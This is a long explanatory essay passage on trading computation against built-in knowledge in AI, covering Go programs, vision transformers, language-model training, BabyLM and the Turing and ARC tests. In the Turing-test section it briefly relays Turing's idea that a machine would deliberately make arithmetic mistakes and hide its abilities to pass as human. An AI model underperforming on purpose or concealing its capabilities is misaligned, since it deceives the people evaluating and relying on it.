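Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, measured how much computation a little knowledge of the game can save. His program, KataGo, starts from random play like AlphaZero, but its inputs include facts about ladders and about which stones are safe. In training, it also predicts the final score and who will own each point on the board, so if it loses because it misjudged one corner, it gets feedback about that corner as well as the loss.

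Wu removed each kind of help in turn and trained KataGo for about two days. The program needed about 1.55 times as much computation to reach the same strength without the hand-made inputs, and about 1.65 times as much without the predictions of score and ownership. Wu warns that these figures are approximate and would probably differ in a full-length run.

In a blind search, either kind of help would be worth surprisingly little, less than one bit. An explanation of ladders would take far more than one bit to write down. The network can learn this knowledge with little computation because, unlike a blind search, it gets feedback along the way.

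Better general methods reduced the computation needed much more than Go knowledge did. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation. If the savings from the two kinds of Go knowledge multiply, they account for a factor of about 2.6. Much of the remaining factor of about 20 came from techniques that could work for other games, such as mixing many quick searches with a few thorough ones.

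### Convolution, a structure borrowed from animal vision

All these Go programs treated the board as a picture and used convolutional networks, which engineers had developed for recognising images. A convolutional network slides a small filter, often three pixels by three, across the whole picture to detect the same pattern everywhere. Later layers combine simple patterns such as edges into more complicated ones. This design builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

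These assumptions greatly reduce the number of connection strengths the network has to learn. A 224 × 224 black-and-white picture has 50,176 pixels. A layer that connected every pixel to every point in an output of the same size would have about 2.5 billion connection strengths to learn, whereas a single three-by-three filter has nine.

The idea for convolutional networks came from biology. In the 1950s and 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that each angle-selective cell in a cat's visual cortex responds to only one small part of the visual field. In 1980 the computer scientist Kunihiko Fukushima designed an artificial network with a similar structure. The resemblance is loose, because a convolutional network uses the same filter across the whole image, while a brain has separate cells for each part of the visual field.

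Convolution suits Go well because the rules concern neighbouring points and apply equally all over the board. It may also explain why AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only late in training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn. A convolutional network combines neighbouring points layer by layer, so it needs many layers to follow the chase in a ladder across the board.

### The vision transformer

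In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google (2020) tested what would happen if a network had to learn most of this structure for itself. They changed the transformer, the kind of network behind language models, as little as possible. Their vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and treats them like the words of a sentence. The network can combine information from any of the patches, but at the start of training it has no information about which ones are next to each other.

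The researchers trained both kinds of network on labelled photographs, gave them some further training for each test, and compared their accuracy. The convolutional networks did better when the first stage used 1.3 million photographs, but the vision transformer did better when it used 303 million. With the larger collection, the largest transformer labelled 88.55% of a standard set of test images correctly, against 87.54% for the best convolutional network. In a separate test of two networks of similar speed, trained on parts of the larger collection, the transformer was much worse with 9 million photographs but better with 90 million.

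Convolution builds in a good guess about pictures, which keeps a network from learning accidental patterns when it has few examples. With enough examples, a network can learn what is true in the guess as well as the exceptions, such as connections between distant parts of a picture. The trained transformer had learned some of the structure that convolution builds in. Its internal codes for neighbouring patches had become similar, with rows and columns visible in them, and parts of its early layers used only nearby patches, much as a convolutional filter does.

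The transformer needed more data. With plenty of photographs, it matched a convolutional network's accuracy with two to four times less computation. Leaving out a specialisation therefore doesn't always require more computation, if enough data exists. But 303 million photographs is a lot of data. A person looking at one per second for 16 hours a day would need more than 14 years to see them all.

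### Does scale make a network more like a brain?

In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) compared more than 600 image-recognition networks with the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. They tested how well each network's internal activity predicted the responses of recorded neurons to pictures not used for fitting. They also compared behaviour by checking whether the network confused the same objects as primates do.

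Networks with more built-in structure had an early advantage. Some convolutional networks matched the neurons fairly well before any training, so their structure alone accounted for part of the resemblance. Vision transformers matched the neurons less well at first and needed more data to catch up, but with enough training the different designs did about equally well.

More training improved the two kinds of match very differently. If C is the training compute in units of 10^13 FLOP, and a score of 1 is a perfect match, the fitted curves are

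behaviour: 1 − 1.4 × C^−0.06

neurons: 0.48 − 0.55 × C^−0.16.

The match with neurons levels off at 0.48, and by 10^21 FLOP it is within 0.03 of that limit. The match with behaviour does not level off, but it improves very slowly. On this curve, a score of 0.9 would take roughly 10^32 FLOP, about 100,000 times the reported training compute of GPT-6 Astra. That extrapolation is too long to take literally. The networks also learned only from labelled pictures, so other training might give better results.

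Gokce and Schrimpf conclude that larger versions of current networks may be enough to match how people recognise objects, but won't produce better models of the visual brain. This limit matters much more for emulating a brain than for building a machine that looks intelligent, because people judge intelligence by behaviour.

### The Bitter Lesson and Marcus's objection

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), argued from such cases that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into their programs. In his account, this helps for a while, but then progress levels off and a general method that can use more computation overtakes those programs. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more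 computation, and advised researchers to build in ways of discovering knowledge rather than the knowledge itself.

The psychologist Gary Marcus had argued nearly the opposite a year earlier in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The paper responded to DeepMind's claim that its programs learned from a blank slate. Marcus pointed out that people had supplied the rules of the game, the tree search and the convolutional structure. He took this as evidence that AI needs built-in machinery, and thought researchers should work out which kinds.

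Marcus was right that AlphaGo Zero didn't start from a blank slate. DeepMind's researchers list the rules and the grid-shaped input among the knowledge they supplied. They also built in search, which raised the network's Elo rating from 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, to 5,185. But Sutton counts search as a general method, so this result supports him as well. Convolution is a better example of the kind of knowledge he wanted to leave out, and the vision transformer later showed that a network could do without most of that knowledge.

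The rules may have been the most valuable knowledge, because they let the program play any number of games and determine with certainty who had won. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero reduced its reliance on them by learning to predict the consequences of its moves instead of using the rules to look ahead. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, but it still practised in a simulated game that enforced the rules and provided the result.

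Sutton's pattern is therefore most convincing where practice is plentiful and success is easy to check. Go provides unlimited practice, and the internet provides hundreds of millions of photographs. Marcus's objection is strongest for tasks like folding laundry, where each attempt by a robot takes time and somebody has to collect the examples. The robot's builders may have too little data to reach the crossover for years, and until then built-in structure is likely to win.

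### Better than people, but only at one thing

AlphaZero used the same learning method for three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, so the one that had mastered Go couldn't play chess. The method also suited mainly games in which two players see the whole board and one player's gain is the other's loss, and few problems in ordinary life are like that.

The image networks were similarly narrow. They could label photographs more reliably than earlier systems, but they couldn't explain what was happening in a photograph or answer a question about it. None of these systems looked generally intelligent, no matter how much better than people it was at its own task. The transformer had already proved more versatile in language, where a single network could learn many tasks from the same text.

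## Language models and the data a child needs

Large language models are the compute route's main success so far. Their builders don't program in grammar, a basic grasp of objects or numbers, or a list of skills like the one Cosmides and Tooby proposed. A model starts as a transformer with random parameters (the adjustable numbers that set the strength of its connections) and gets nearly all its abilities from training. But that training requires more words than 100,000 childhoods would supply.

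### Predicting the next word

Training has two main stages. In the first, called pretraining, the network works through text in pieces called tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word on average. At every point it gives each possible next token a probability. The training procedure then changes the parameters slightly, so that the token that really came next would have got a higher one. The penalty for each token, called the loss, is

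loss = −log₂ p,

where p is the probability the network gave to the right token. Suppose the text reads "the cat sat on the mat". If the network gave "mat" a probability of 1/4, the loss is 2 bits, and if it gave 1/2, the loss is 1 bit. Researchers often convert the average loss into perplexity. An average loss of 2 bits is a perplexity of 4, because the network does as well as someone guessing among four equally likely words.

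Predicting text is a simple goal, but a network can't get very good at it by learning only spelling and grammar. It needs arithmetic to predict the last line of a calculation and some knowledge of chess to predict the next remark in a chess commentary. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most methods in modern AI only make use of the intelligence that comes from this one process.

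The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem, and a grader scores the result. Training then makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. According to Jared Kaplan (2026) of Anthropic, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, models learn in this stage to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. This way of learning is inefficient, because a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a single score, as Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who later founded Safe Superintelligence, pointed out in a November 2025 interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*.

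### What training costs in computation

A rule of thumb gives the cost of pretraining:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to change the parameters takes about twice as much again, or 4 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so it took about

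6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Meta published both numbers, but outsiders have to guess them for most newer models. Anthropic gave a partial answer in December 2026, when its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that people tend to overestimate the computation behind its models and that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each. These included some that had advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The figure includes the computation used for reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

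In the same discussion Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, pointed out that "most" does not rule out the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. He had earlier guessed 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Mythos 5 in *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*. Anthropic's statement led him to lower his guess for the smaller Opus 4 series to about 450 billion parameters in use at a time and 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens. By the rule above, that is about 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

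| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Meta's parameter and token counts |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10^26 | Anthropic's statement |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | nearly 10^27 | New York Times estimate |
| Mythos 5 (2026) | 1.3 × 10^27 | Nesov's earlier guess |

A Claude model that took less than 10^26 FLOP to train used at most 2.6 times as much computation as Llama 3.1, yet the Claude models of 2026 can do far more than Llama 3.1. Most of the difference must come from better data and better methods, including much more effective reinforcement learning. Algorithmic progress is the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for the same result. But the 10^26 figure covers a single training run. It leaves out the experiments that led up to that run, and it may leave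 out the computation used for larger models whose output became training data. Nesov suspects that one of the Opus models was trained partly to imitate Mythos.

### A child's hundred million words

By early adolescence, a child has encountered up to about 100 million words. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, which is 120,000 times as many. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need about 130,000 years to read them all. If Nesov's guess is right, the Opus 4 models were trained on 200,000 times as many words as a child encounters by early adolescence.

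Children need fewer than the 100 million words to learn grammar. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites evidence that children process sentence structure much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words.

Counting words leaves out most of what a child takes in, though. By one common estimate, each eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over five years of 12-hour days, two eyes would send about 2 × 10^14 bytes, roughly three times as much as Llama 3.1's training text at four bytes per token. But this comparison overstates the child's advantage, since one second of a living room looks much like the next. Sutskever remembers that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive among them, though he had spent most of his childhood in his parents' house. And children who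 are blind from birth still learn to talk, so sight can't explain how children manage with trillions fewer words than a model.

Children also act on the world and get answers from other people. A toddler who asks for juice and gets milk learns something that a transcript of the exchange would teach much less well. Bazin and colleagues add that parents point, follow the child's gaze and talk about things in view, so children may learn more from their words than from a television's. Giving a model the same advantage is hard. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) found that neither training on dialogue nor reinforcement learning inspired by child development was enough to make a small model communicate well.

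A network that starts with random parameters has to get from text everything a child inherits, as Zador warned. A child's brain may also do more with each word. By Carlsmith's central estimate, it does about a thousand times as much computation per word heard as Llama 3.1's training did per word of text, though most of that surely goes to seeing, moving and everything else a child does between words.

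### BabyLM: training on a child's share

Since 2023 a competition called BabyLM has tested how much a language model can learn from a number of words realistic for a child. Entrants may use at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. The rules allow up to ten passes through the text and set no limit on computation, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). BabyLM is therefore a fairly direct test of whether computation can replace data.

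The main test of grammar, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ on one point, such as "the keys to the shed are missing" and "the keys to the shed is missing". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 0.5. Bazin and colleagues report that the best entry, GPT-BERT, scored 0.81 after training on 10 million words and 0.86 after training on 100 million. Individual people score about 0.9, and the combined judgement of 20 people scores 0.96.

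GPT-BERT comes from the 2024 round. Winners in 2025 refined its design so that training focuses less on words that are easy to predict, but they did not beat its BLiMP scores. That may be because the limit of ten passes over the training data was introduced only in 2025. The 2026 round added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

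The networks score well below 0.86 on the constructions that matter most for the argument about inherited knowledge. Noam Chomsky argued in 1965 that the sentences a child hears are consistent with infinitely many grammars, yet children all settle on the same kind of rules, so they must inherit constraints on what a grammar can be. For example, a child could learn to turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question by moving the first "is" to the front, which gives "is the dog that barking is hungry?", or by moving the "is" of the main clause. Short sentences such as "the dog is hungry" fit both rules. Children pick the main-clause rule, but networks trained on 9.6 million words of conversation with children did not. On a newer test of such constructions, a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 0.65, and it did hardly better than chance on forming questions. Raising the training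 text to 50 million words made no difference.

Even the better scores somewhat overstate how well the models learn from as little language as a child hears. A model that makes ten passes through 100 million words trains on a billion words in total, while a child hears each sentence once. BabyLM's organisers replied in 2024 that people can go back over what they remember. Only about a tenth of GPT-BERT's training text was speech to children. A third came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style writing produced by a language model that had trained on far more text than any child hears. GPT-BERT therefore got some of the benefit of that larger training despite its small word limit.

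More realistic text hasn't helped much either. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of children's conversations got the same BLiMP score as those trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Sorting the text from simple to complicated, as parents roughly do, gave no consistent improvement. Bazin and colleagues infer that children and these networks learn in different ways, or that children use information, such as who is talking, that a network can't get from text. They add that this doesn't prove Chomsky right, but it does mean that nobody can yet cite language models as proof that the amount of language a child hears is enough to learn grammar without inherited constraints.

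So far, computation has replaced only a little of the data. But most entrants have modest academic budgets, and a leading company might train a better model on 100 million words if it had a reason to try.

### Giving a network priors by practice

A builder could start a network with something like a child's priors instead of random parameters. McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried this with artificial languages in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. One of these languages contains every string made of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs: AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on.

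They used a program that invents such languages by combining basic operations, with simple combinations the most likely. Each round of practice started with a new language. A copy of the network trained on some strings from that language and then took a test on others. They used the test result only to improve the parameters the next copy would start from, and threw the trained copy away. After 25,000 rounds, the network's starting parameters let it learn this kind of language quickly. Evolution is roughly similar, since an animal's own learning dies with it but its success affects how later animals are born.

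By the researchers' measure, the practised network could then learn a new language from as few as ten strings. It did far better than an ordinary network and about as well as a program that explicitly weighs simple rules against the evidence. It also learned some English syntax from ordinary sentences.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) denies that the network acquired a prior. A true prior keeps a learner biased towards simple rules, however long it trains. McCoy and Griffiths stopped each training run after 6 to 15 passes. When Well and colleagues let training continue, the network began to memorise its examples and got worse at predicting new strings. They also criticise the scoring, which counted only the 25 most common strings in each language, many of which had appeared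 in training. On a stricter test with the As and Bs, a network trained on 1,000 strings, none with more than 16 As, correctly predicted the endings only of strings with up to 38 As. The program it was supposed to match had learned the rule itself, which works for any number of As.

Whether "prior" is the right word matters less to somebody trying to build a fast learner. The critics' own results favour the method more than their conclusion suggests. After training on ten strings, none with more than four As, the network was still correct at 51 As. After training on 100,000 strings, it was correct only up to 45. Nearly all its ability to count must have come from the 25,000 rounds of practice, and that ability was approximate.

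The practice takes computation up front, so it saves computation overall only if the network goes on to learn enough new languages. The method would also be harder to apply to general intelligence. McCoy and Griffiths could train the right priors into their network because they already had a program that expressed them, but nobody has a program that generates the problems of ancestral life in the right proportions.

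### "Crappy evolution"

Ordinary pretraining might do this job without any such program. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued for this in an October 2025 interview, Patel's *Andrej Karpathy*. Like Zador, he thinks evolution builds a great deal into newborn animals. Training a network to imitate what people have put on the internet also builds in a lot of knowledge and ability. He calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point from which reinforcement learning can work.

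Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Karpathy, objected that the genome is so small that evolution must mostly pass on a way of learning, whereas pretraining fills a network with facts. Karpathy granted that this was a fair objection, but he thinks that during pretraining the network also develops general methods for working with patterns. He suspects that the stored knowledge interferes with them, and would like to remove most of the knowledge and keep the methods, which he calls the "cognitive core".

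The best evidence for his view is in-context learning. A trained model given a few examples of an unfamiliar pattern in a prompt will often continue the pattern correctly without any change to its parameters. Patel compared how much information a model stores per token in pretraining and in a prompt. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its parameters hold about 0.07 bits per token of training text. While processing a prompt, it keeps about 320 kilobytes per token, which is 35 million times as much. Much of that memory is probably redundant, so the ratio doesn't measure how much the model has learned. But it helps explain why a model needs to see a fact many times in pretraining and only once in a prompt.

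If pretraining stands in for evolution, then comparing its 12 trillion words with a child's 100 million is unfair, and we should compare the child's learning with the model's learning from a prompt. That comparison is also imperfect, because a child can remember what they learned days later, while a model loses what it learned from a prompt unless somebody saves it as text or trains the model on it.

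Karpathy's description of the method is still accurate, though the cognitive core remains a proposal. In their posts of late 2026, Pachocki and Kaplan describe pretraining as the foundation, with other training built on top of it.

### Do models generalise worse than people?

Sutskever told Patel that pretraining is meant to play the role of both evolution and childhood, but that the resulting models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." He said a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and wouldn't make the mistakes that models make.

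Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks models are an even more extreme version of the first. They train on every contest problem anyone can find, and then on variations of those problems.

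Sutskever accepts that people need less practice at tasks involving sight and movement because they inherit priors for these abilities, which animals have needed for hundreds of millions of years. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because most of the vision required is inherited. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and our ancestors did neither. He infers that people have a better learning method, which engineers could discover.

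This argument is good but not decisive. Mathematics is new, but it may draw on an older grasp of number and space. Evolution would also have built a better learning method into brains, so AI builders might still have to copy it, though as Byrnes argued, that would be much easier than copying a thousand separate skills. Sutskever himself suggested that neurons may do more computation than researchers think. If so, people may learn more from each example because they use more computation on it.

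Sutskever also suggested that emotions are a part of this inheritance that text may not supply. He described a man who had lost his emotions to brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions tell people how well they are doing long before the final result, as losing a piece tells a chess player that the game is going badly. Such signals are fairly simple, and if evolution supplied them, they are among the specialisations most worth copying. He said pretraining might teach a model something equivalent, but it isn't obvious that it does.

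Sutskever also said in the interview that making everything 100 times larger would not transform what models can do, and that progress would depend on research again. In the year since, gains from pretraining have sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, tested on private company code that had been kept out of training. The logarithm of their perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Anthropic's data also show a marked fall in loss for an unreleased model from November 2026. These gains are hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining could do little more to improve models. They are easier to reconcile with Sutskever's emphasis on research, since Nesov attributes part of the recent progress to new methods that he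 thinks help about as much as tripling the computation.

Better prediction of unseen code is generalisation in a sense, but only to more code. It doesn't show how many examples a model needs to learn something new, which was Sutskever's complaint. The evidence still favours him on this point. Companies still train models on enormous collections of text, and the BabyLM entries trained on only about as much language as a child receives remain below human level. But poor sample efficiency has not kept models from doing a great deal of intellectually demanding work, because training on far more data has made up for it.

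### Human abilities at second hand

Neither the comparison with evolution nor the one with childhood accounts for the fact that people wrote the text. Someone who writes "she caught the glass before it hit the floor" has already used an evolved visual system to pick out the glass, a sense of how objects fall, and an understanding of what another person was trying to do, and the sentence contains the results. A network that learns to predict millions of such sentences has to reproduce many of the distinctions that human brains make, without inheriting any of the machinery that makes them. Sutskever described the training text as "the whole world as projected by people onto text".

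If that is right, language models combine the two routes. Their design has few built-in specialisations, but they learn from data full of human ones, as Figure's robots did from films of chores.

Karpathy's career provides some evidence for this. At OpenAI he worked on agents that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse and tried to learn from rewards alone. They pressed keys more or less at random, so they almost never earned a reward and had almost nothing to learn from. AlphaZero could start from random play because even random games of Go have a winner, but an agent clicking at random on a travel site will almost never book a flight. Companies later got computer-using agents to work by starting from a language model.

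Abilities learned second-hand from text are likely to be patchy. People write at length about law, medicine and programming, but very little about how to balance a tray or tell by touch that a screw is going in crooked, because readers either can already do these things or must learn them by practice. Robots' continuing trouble with housework fits this explanation, but robots also have much less data of any kind, which could explain the trouble too.

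In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel drew the stronger conclusion that gradual improvements to that year's language models would not lead to human-level AI with any realistic amount of computation. He argued that the models could handle only the kinds of task that appear on the internet, a range so wide that it looks general to any one person. People go beyond that range, which is why the internet is full of tasks that nobody could have done a century ago. He also listed long chains of reasoning among the models' weaknesses.

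Models of late 2026 are good at long chains of reasoning, and some of them were trained with less than three times the compute of Llama 3.1. Goertzel could fairly reply that reinforcement learning was more than a gradual improvement. It lets a model practise on problems whose answers a program can check, including problems that nobody has written a solution to, so the model is no longer limited by the abilities of the people who wrote its training text. According to Sutskever, companies appeared by late 2025 to be using more computation for this stage than for pretraining. As that share grows, a model's abilities depend less on what people have written, at least in subjects like mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

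## Turing's test and the ARC puzzles: does AI now look generally intelligent?

Language models can do much of what educated people do at a desk. Whether this makes them look generally intelligent depends on what people accept as a sign of general intelligence, and two tests have influenced that more than any others. Alan Turing's test, from 1950, requires a machine to pass for a person in conversation, while François Chollet's ARC puzzles, from 2019, require it to work out rules it hasn't seen before. AI systems have now passed Turing's test and come close to perfect scores on Chollet's, but people still disagree about whether these systems look generally intelligent.

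### Passing for a person in five minutes

Turing proposed his test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He started from a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. He then replaced the man with a machine and asked how often the interrogator would guess wrong. He preferred this question to "Can machines think?", which he found too vague to be worth discussing. In the version most people now call the Turing test, the interrogator talks to one person and one machine and has to pick out the person.

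Typed conversation suited Turing because an interrogator can bring up almost any subject. In his sample exchange, the interrogator asks for a poem, a sum and a chess move. The machine declines to write the poem, then spends half a minute on the sum and gets it wrong by 100. Turing explains later in the paper that a machine would have to hide its skill at arithmetic by making such mistakes on purpose, because faultless answers would give it away.

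Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would pick correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questions. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) also gave interrogators five minutes. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time, then said which was the person. The researchers preregistered the experiment and ran it on two separate groups. If interrogators could not tell the two apart, they would pick the AI system as the person half the time.

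Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, far more often than they picked the real person. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56% of cases, which is close enough to half that chance could explain the difference. Both models had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona. Jones and Bergen included two weaker systems as controls, to check that the interrogators could spot a machine at all. Interrogators picked ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's sentences back into questions, 23% of the time, and GPT-4o 21% of the time.

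The controls also show why the result is weak evidence of general intelligence. GPT-4o could write essays and computer programs, and ELIZA could do neither, yet they did about equally well. The persona mattered more than ability. GPT-4.5 won only 36% of the time without instructions to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, and about twice as often with them. Those instructions can't have doubled the model's intelligence, so the test must have mostly measured how well its manner matched what people expect from a stranger online.

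Chollet's objection to chess programs applies here too, since a language model is trained on more conversation than anyone could hear in thousands of lifetimes. Passing a test that lasted several hours with an expert interrogator would be better evidence than passing one with five minutes of small talk, because the expert could probe much further. To pass, the machine would still have to hide whatever it did better than people.

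### How an ARC puzzle works

Chollet's test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle consists of usually about three examples and a question. Each example is a pair of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second.

Suppose the first example shows a black grid containing a red shape made of three touching squares and a blue shape made of five. The answer grid beside it is a single row of five blue squares. In the second example, a green shape has two squares, a yellow one six and a red one four, and the answer is a row of six yellow squares. The third example follows the same pattern with other colours. The solver then gets a new grid with four shapes, the largest made of seven orange squares, and must draw a row of seven orange squares. The solver has two attempts to get the grid size and every square right.

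The first example would fit plenty of other rules, such as "always draw five blue squares", so the solver must find a rule that fits all the examples and seems natural. Guessing is hopeless because ARC uses ten colours and grids of up to 30 × 30, and there are 10^100 ways to colour even a 10 × 10 grid.

To find the rule in this puzzle, a solver has to see touching squares as one object, count them and compare the totals. Chollet restricted the puzzles to core knowledge of this kind, covering objects, number, simple geometry and goals, because a test that used language or facts about the world would favour whoever had studied more. He hoped that giving every puzzle its own rule, based only on what nearly everybody knows by early childhood, would let him measure how well a solver learns from three examples.

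ARC's reliance on core knowledge favours people, who already have it and who see the grid as a picture. A language model usually gets a list of digits, one for each square, and has to work out which squares are neighbours. Its builder also has to give it core knowledge, either by hand or through training, so ARC is a good way to compare the two methods.

According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the foundation that now runs the test, two people scored 97% and 98% on the first version, which is unusually high. *H-ARC*, a 2024 study of 1,729 people by LeGris and colleagues, found an average score of about 64% on the harder of the two public sets of puzzles.

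### From $4,500 a puzzle to $12

For five years, scaling up AI models improved results on other tests but seemed to do little on ARC. GPT-4o scored about 5%. In a competition with a large cash prize, the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024, but nobody won the grand prize. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) took this as strong evidence that nobody had the solution yet.

Within weeks, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%. It was one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, and in this test it made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts the cost at about $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 did slightly better for about $12 a puzzle. Most of that saving came from running far fewer parallel attempts, so it exaggerates how much more efficient the models had become.

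Chollet and his colleagues had a harder version ready, ARC-AGI-2. Its puzzles often combine several rules or use a rule that depends on context, and at least two untrained people had solved each one. In May 2025 *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported a score of 3% for o3. By December 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. The company Poetiq reached 54% at $30 a puzzle by having Google's Gemini 3 Pro write a program for each puzzle, run it on the examples, and revise it until it worked.

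Poetiq's method works because each ARC puzzle includes examples against which a program can be tested. A program that fails to reproduce them must be wrong, so a solver can keep proposing and testing programs, as in Levin's universal search but with far better guesses. Few problems outside puzzles and programming allow answers to be checked this way.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% on the second version of the ARC puzzles in November 2026, and at 98.5% on the first. The second version went from 3% to nearly solved in 18 months.

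Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the test. Researchers at ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each digit in its written reasoning, although their instructions hadn't mentioned colours or ARC. As *ARC Prize 2025* points out, the model must have learned which colour goes with each digit from ARC material in its training data. The scored puzzles were not public, so the model can't simply have looked up the answers, but it could have been trained on thousands of similar ones. This would undermine Chollet's plan to make every puzzle new to the solver.

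### Games without instructions

The third version, from March 2026, replaces puzzles with small video games. The player sees only a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out the rules and the aim by playing. For example, the player might find that one key moves a block, that crossing a certain tile changes the block's shape, and that a door opens only when the block has the right shape.

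ARC Prize set a human baseline by having about 500 members of the public play the games, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. A model scores 100% only if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline, and it gets little credit for levels on which it takes many more. The baseline is somewhat stricter than an average person's performance because it leaves out everyone who gave up.

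*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported at launch that people could solve all the games, while the best models scored under 1%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively, for those two models. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in early July, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* asked whether the low scores showed a real gap or would stop mattering once models had better memory. Two weeks later, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 5 at 30.16%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on another.

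The difference between those two scores comes from memory. Software called a harness shows the model each screen and passes its moves back to the game. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and shortens long histories, using features OpenAI built for its own models. OpenAI had already argued in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that a deliberately generic harness misrepresents models that developers normally run with such features.

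| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, best setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard score for Fable 5.2 comes from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives 81.2%, from the foundation's December results. On either figure, Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra when both use the same harness and loses narrowly when each uses its best harness.

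A better harness can do even more for a weaker model. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, made models write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%, with no tuning of the model itself. But the team measured this themselves on games anyone could study, and they reran games that went badly and kept the better score.

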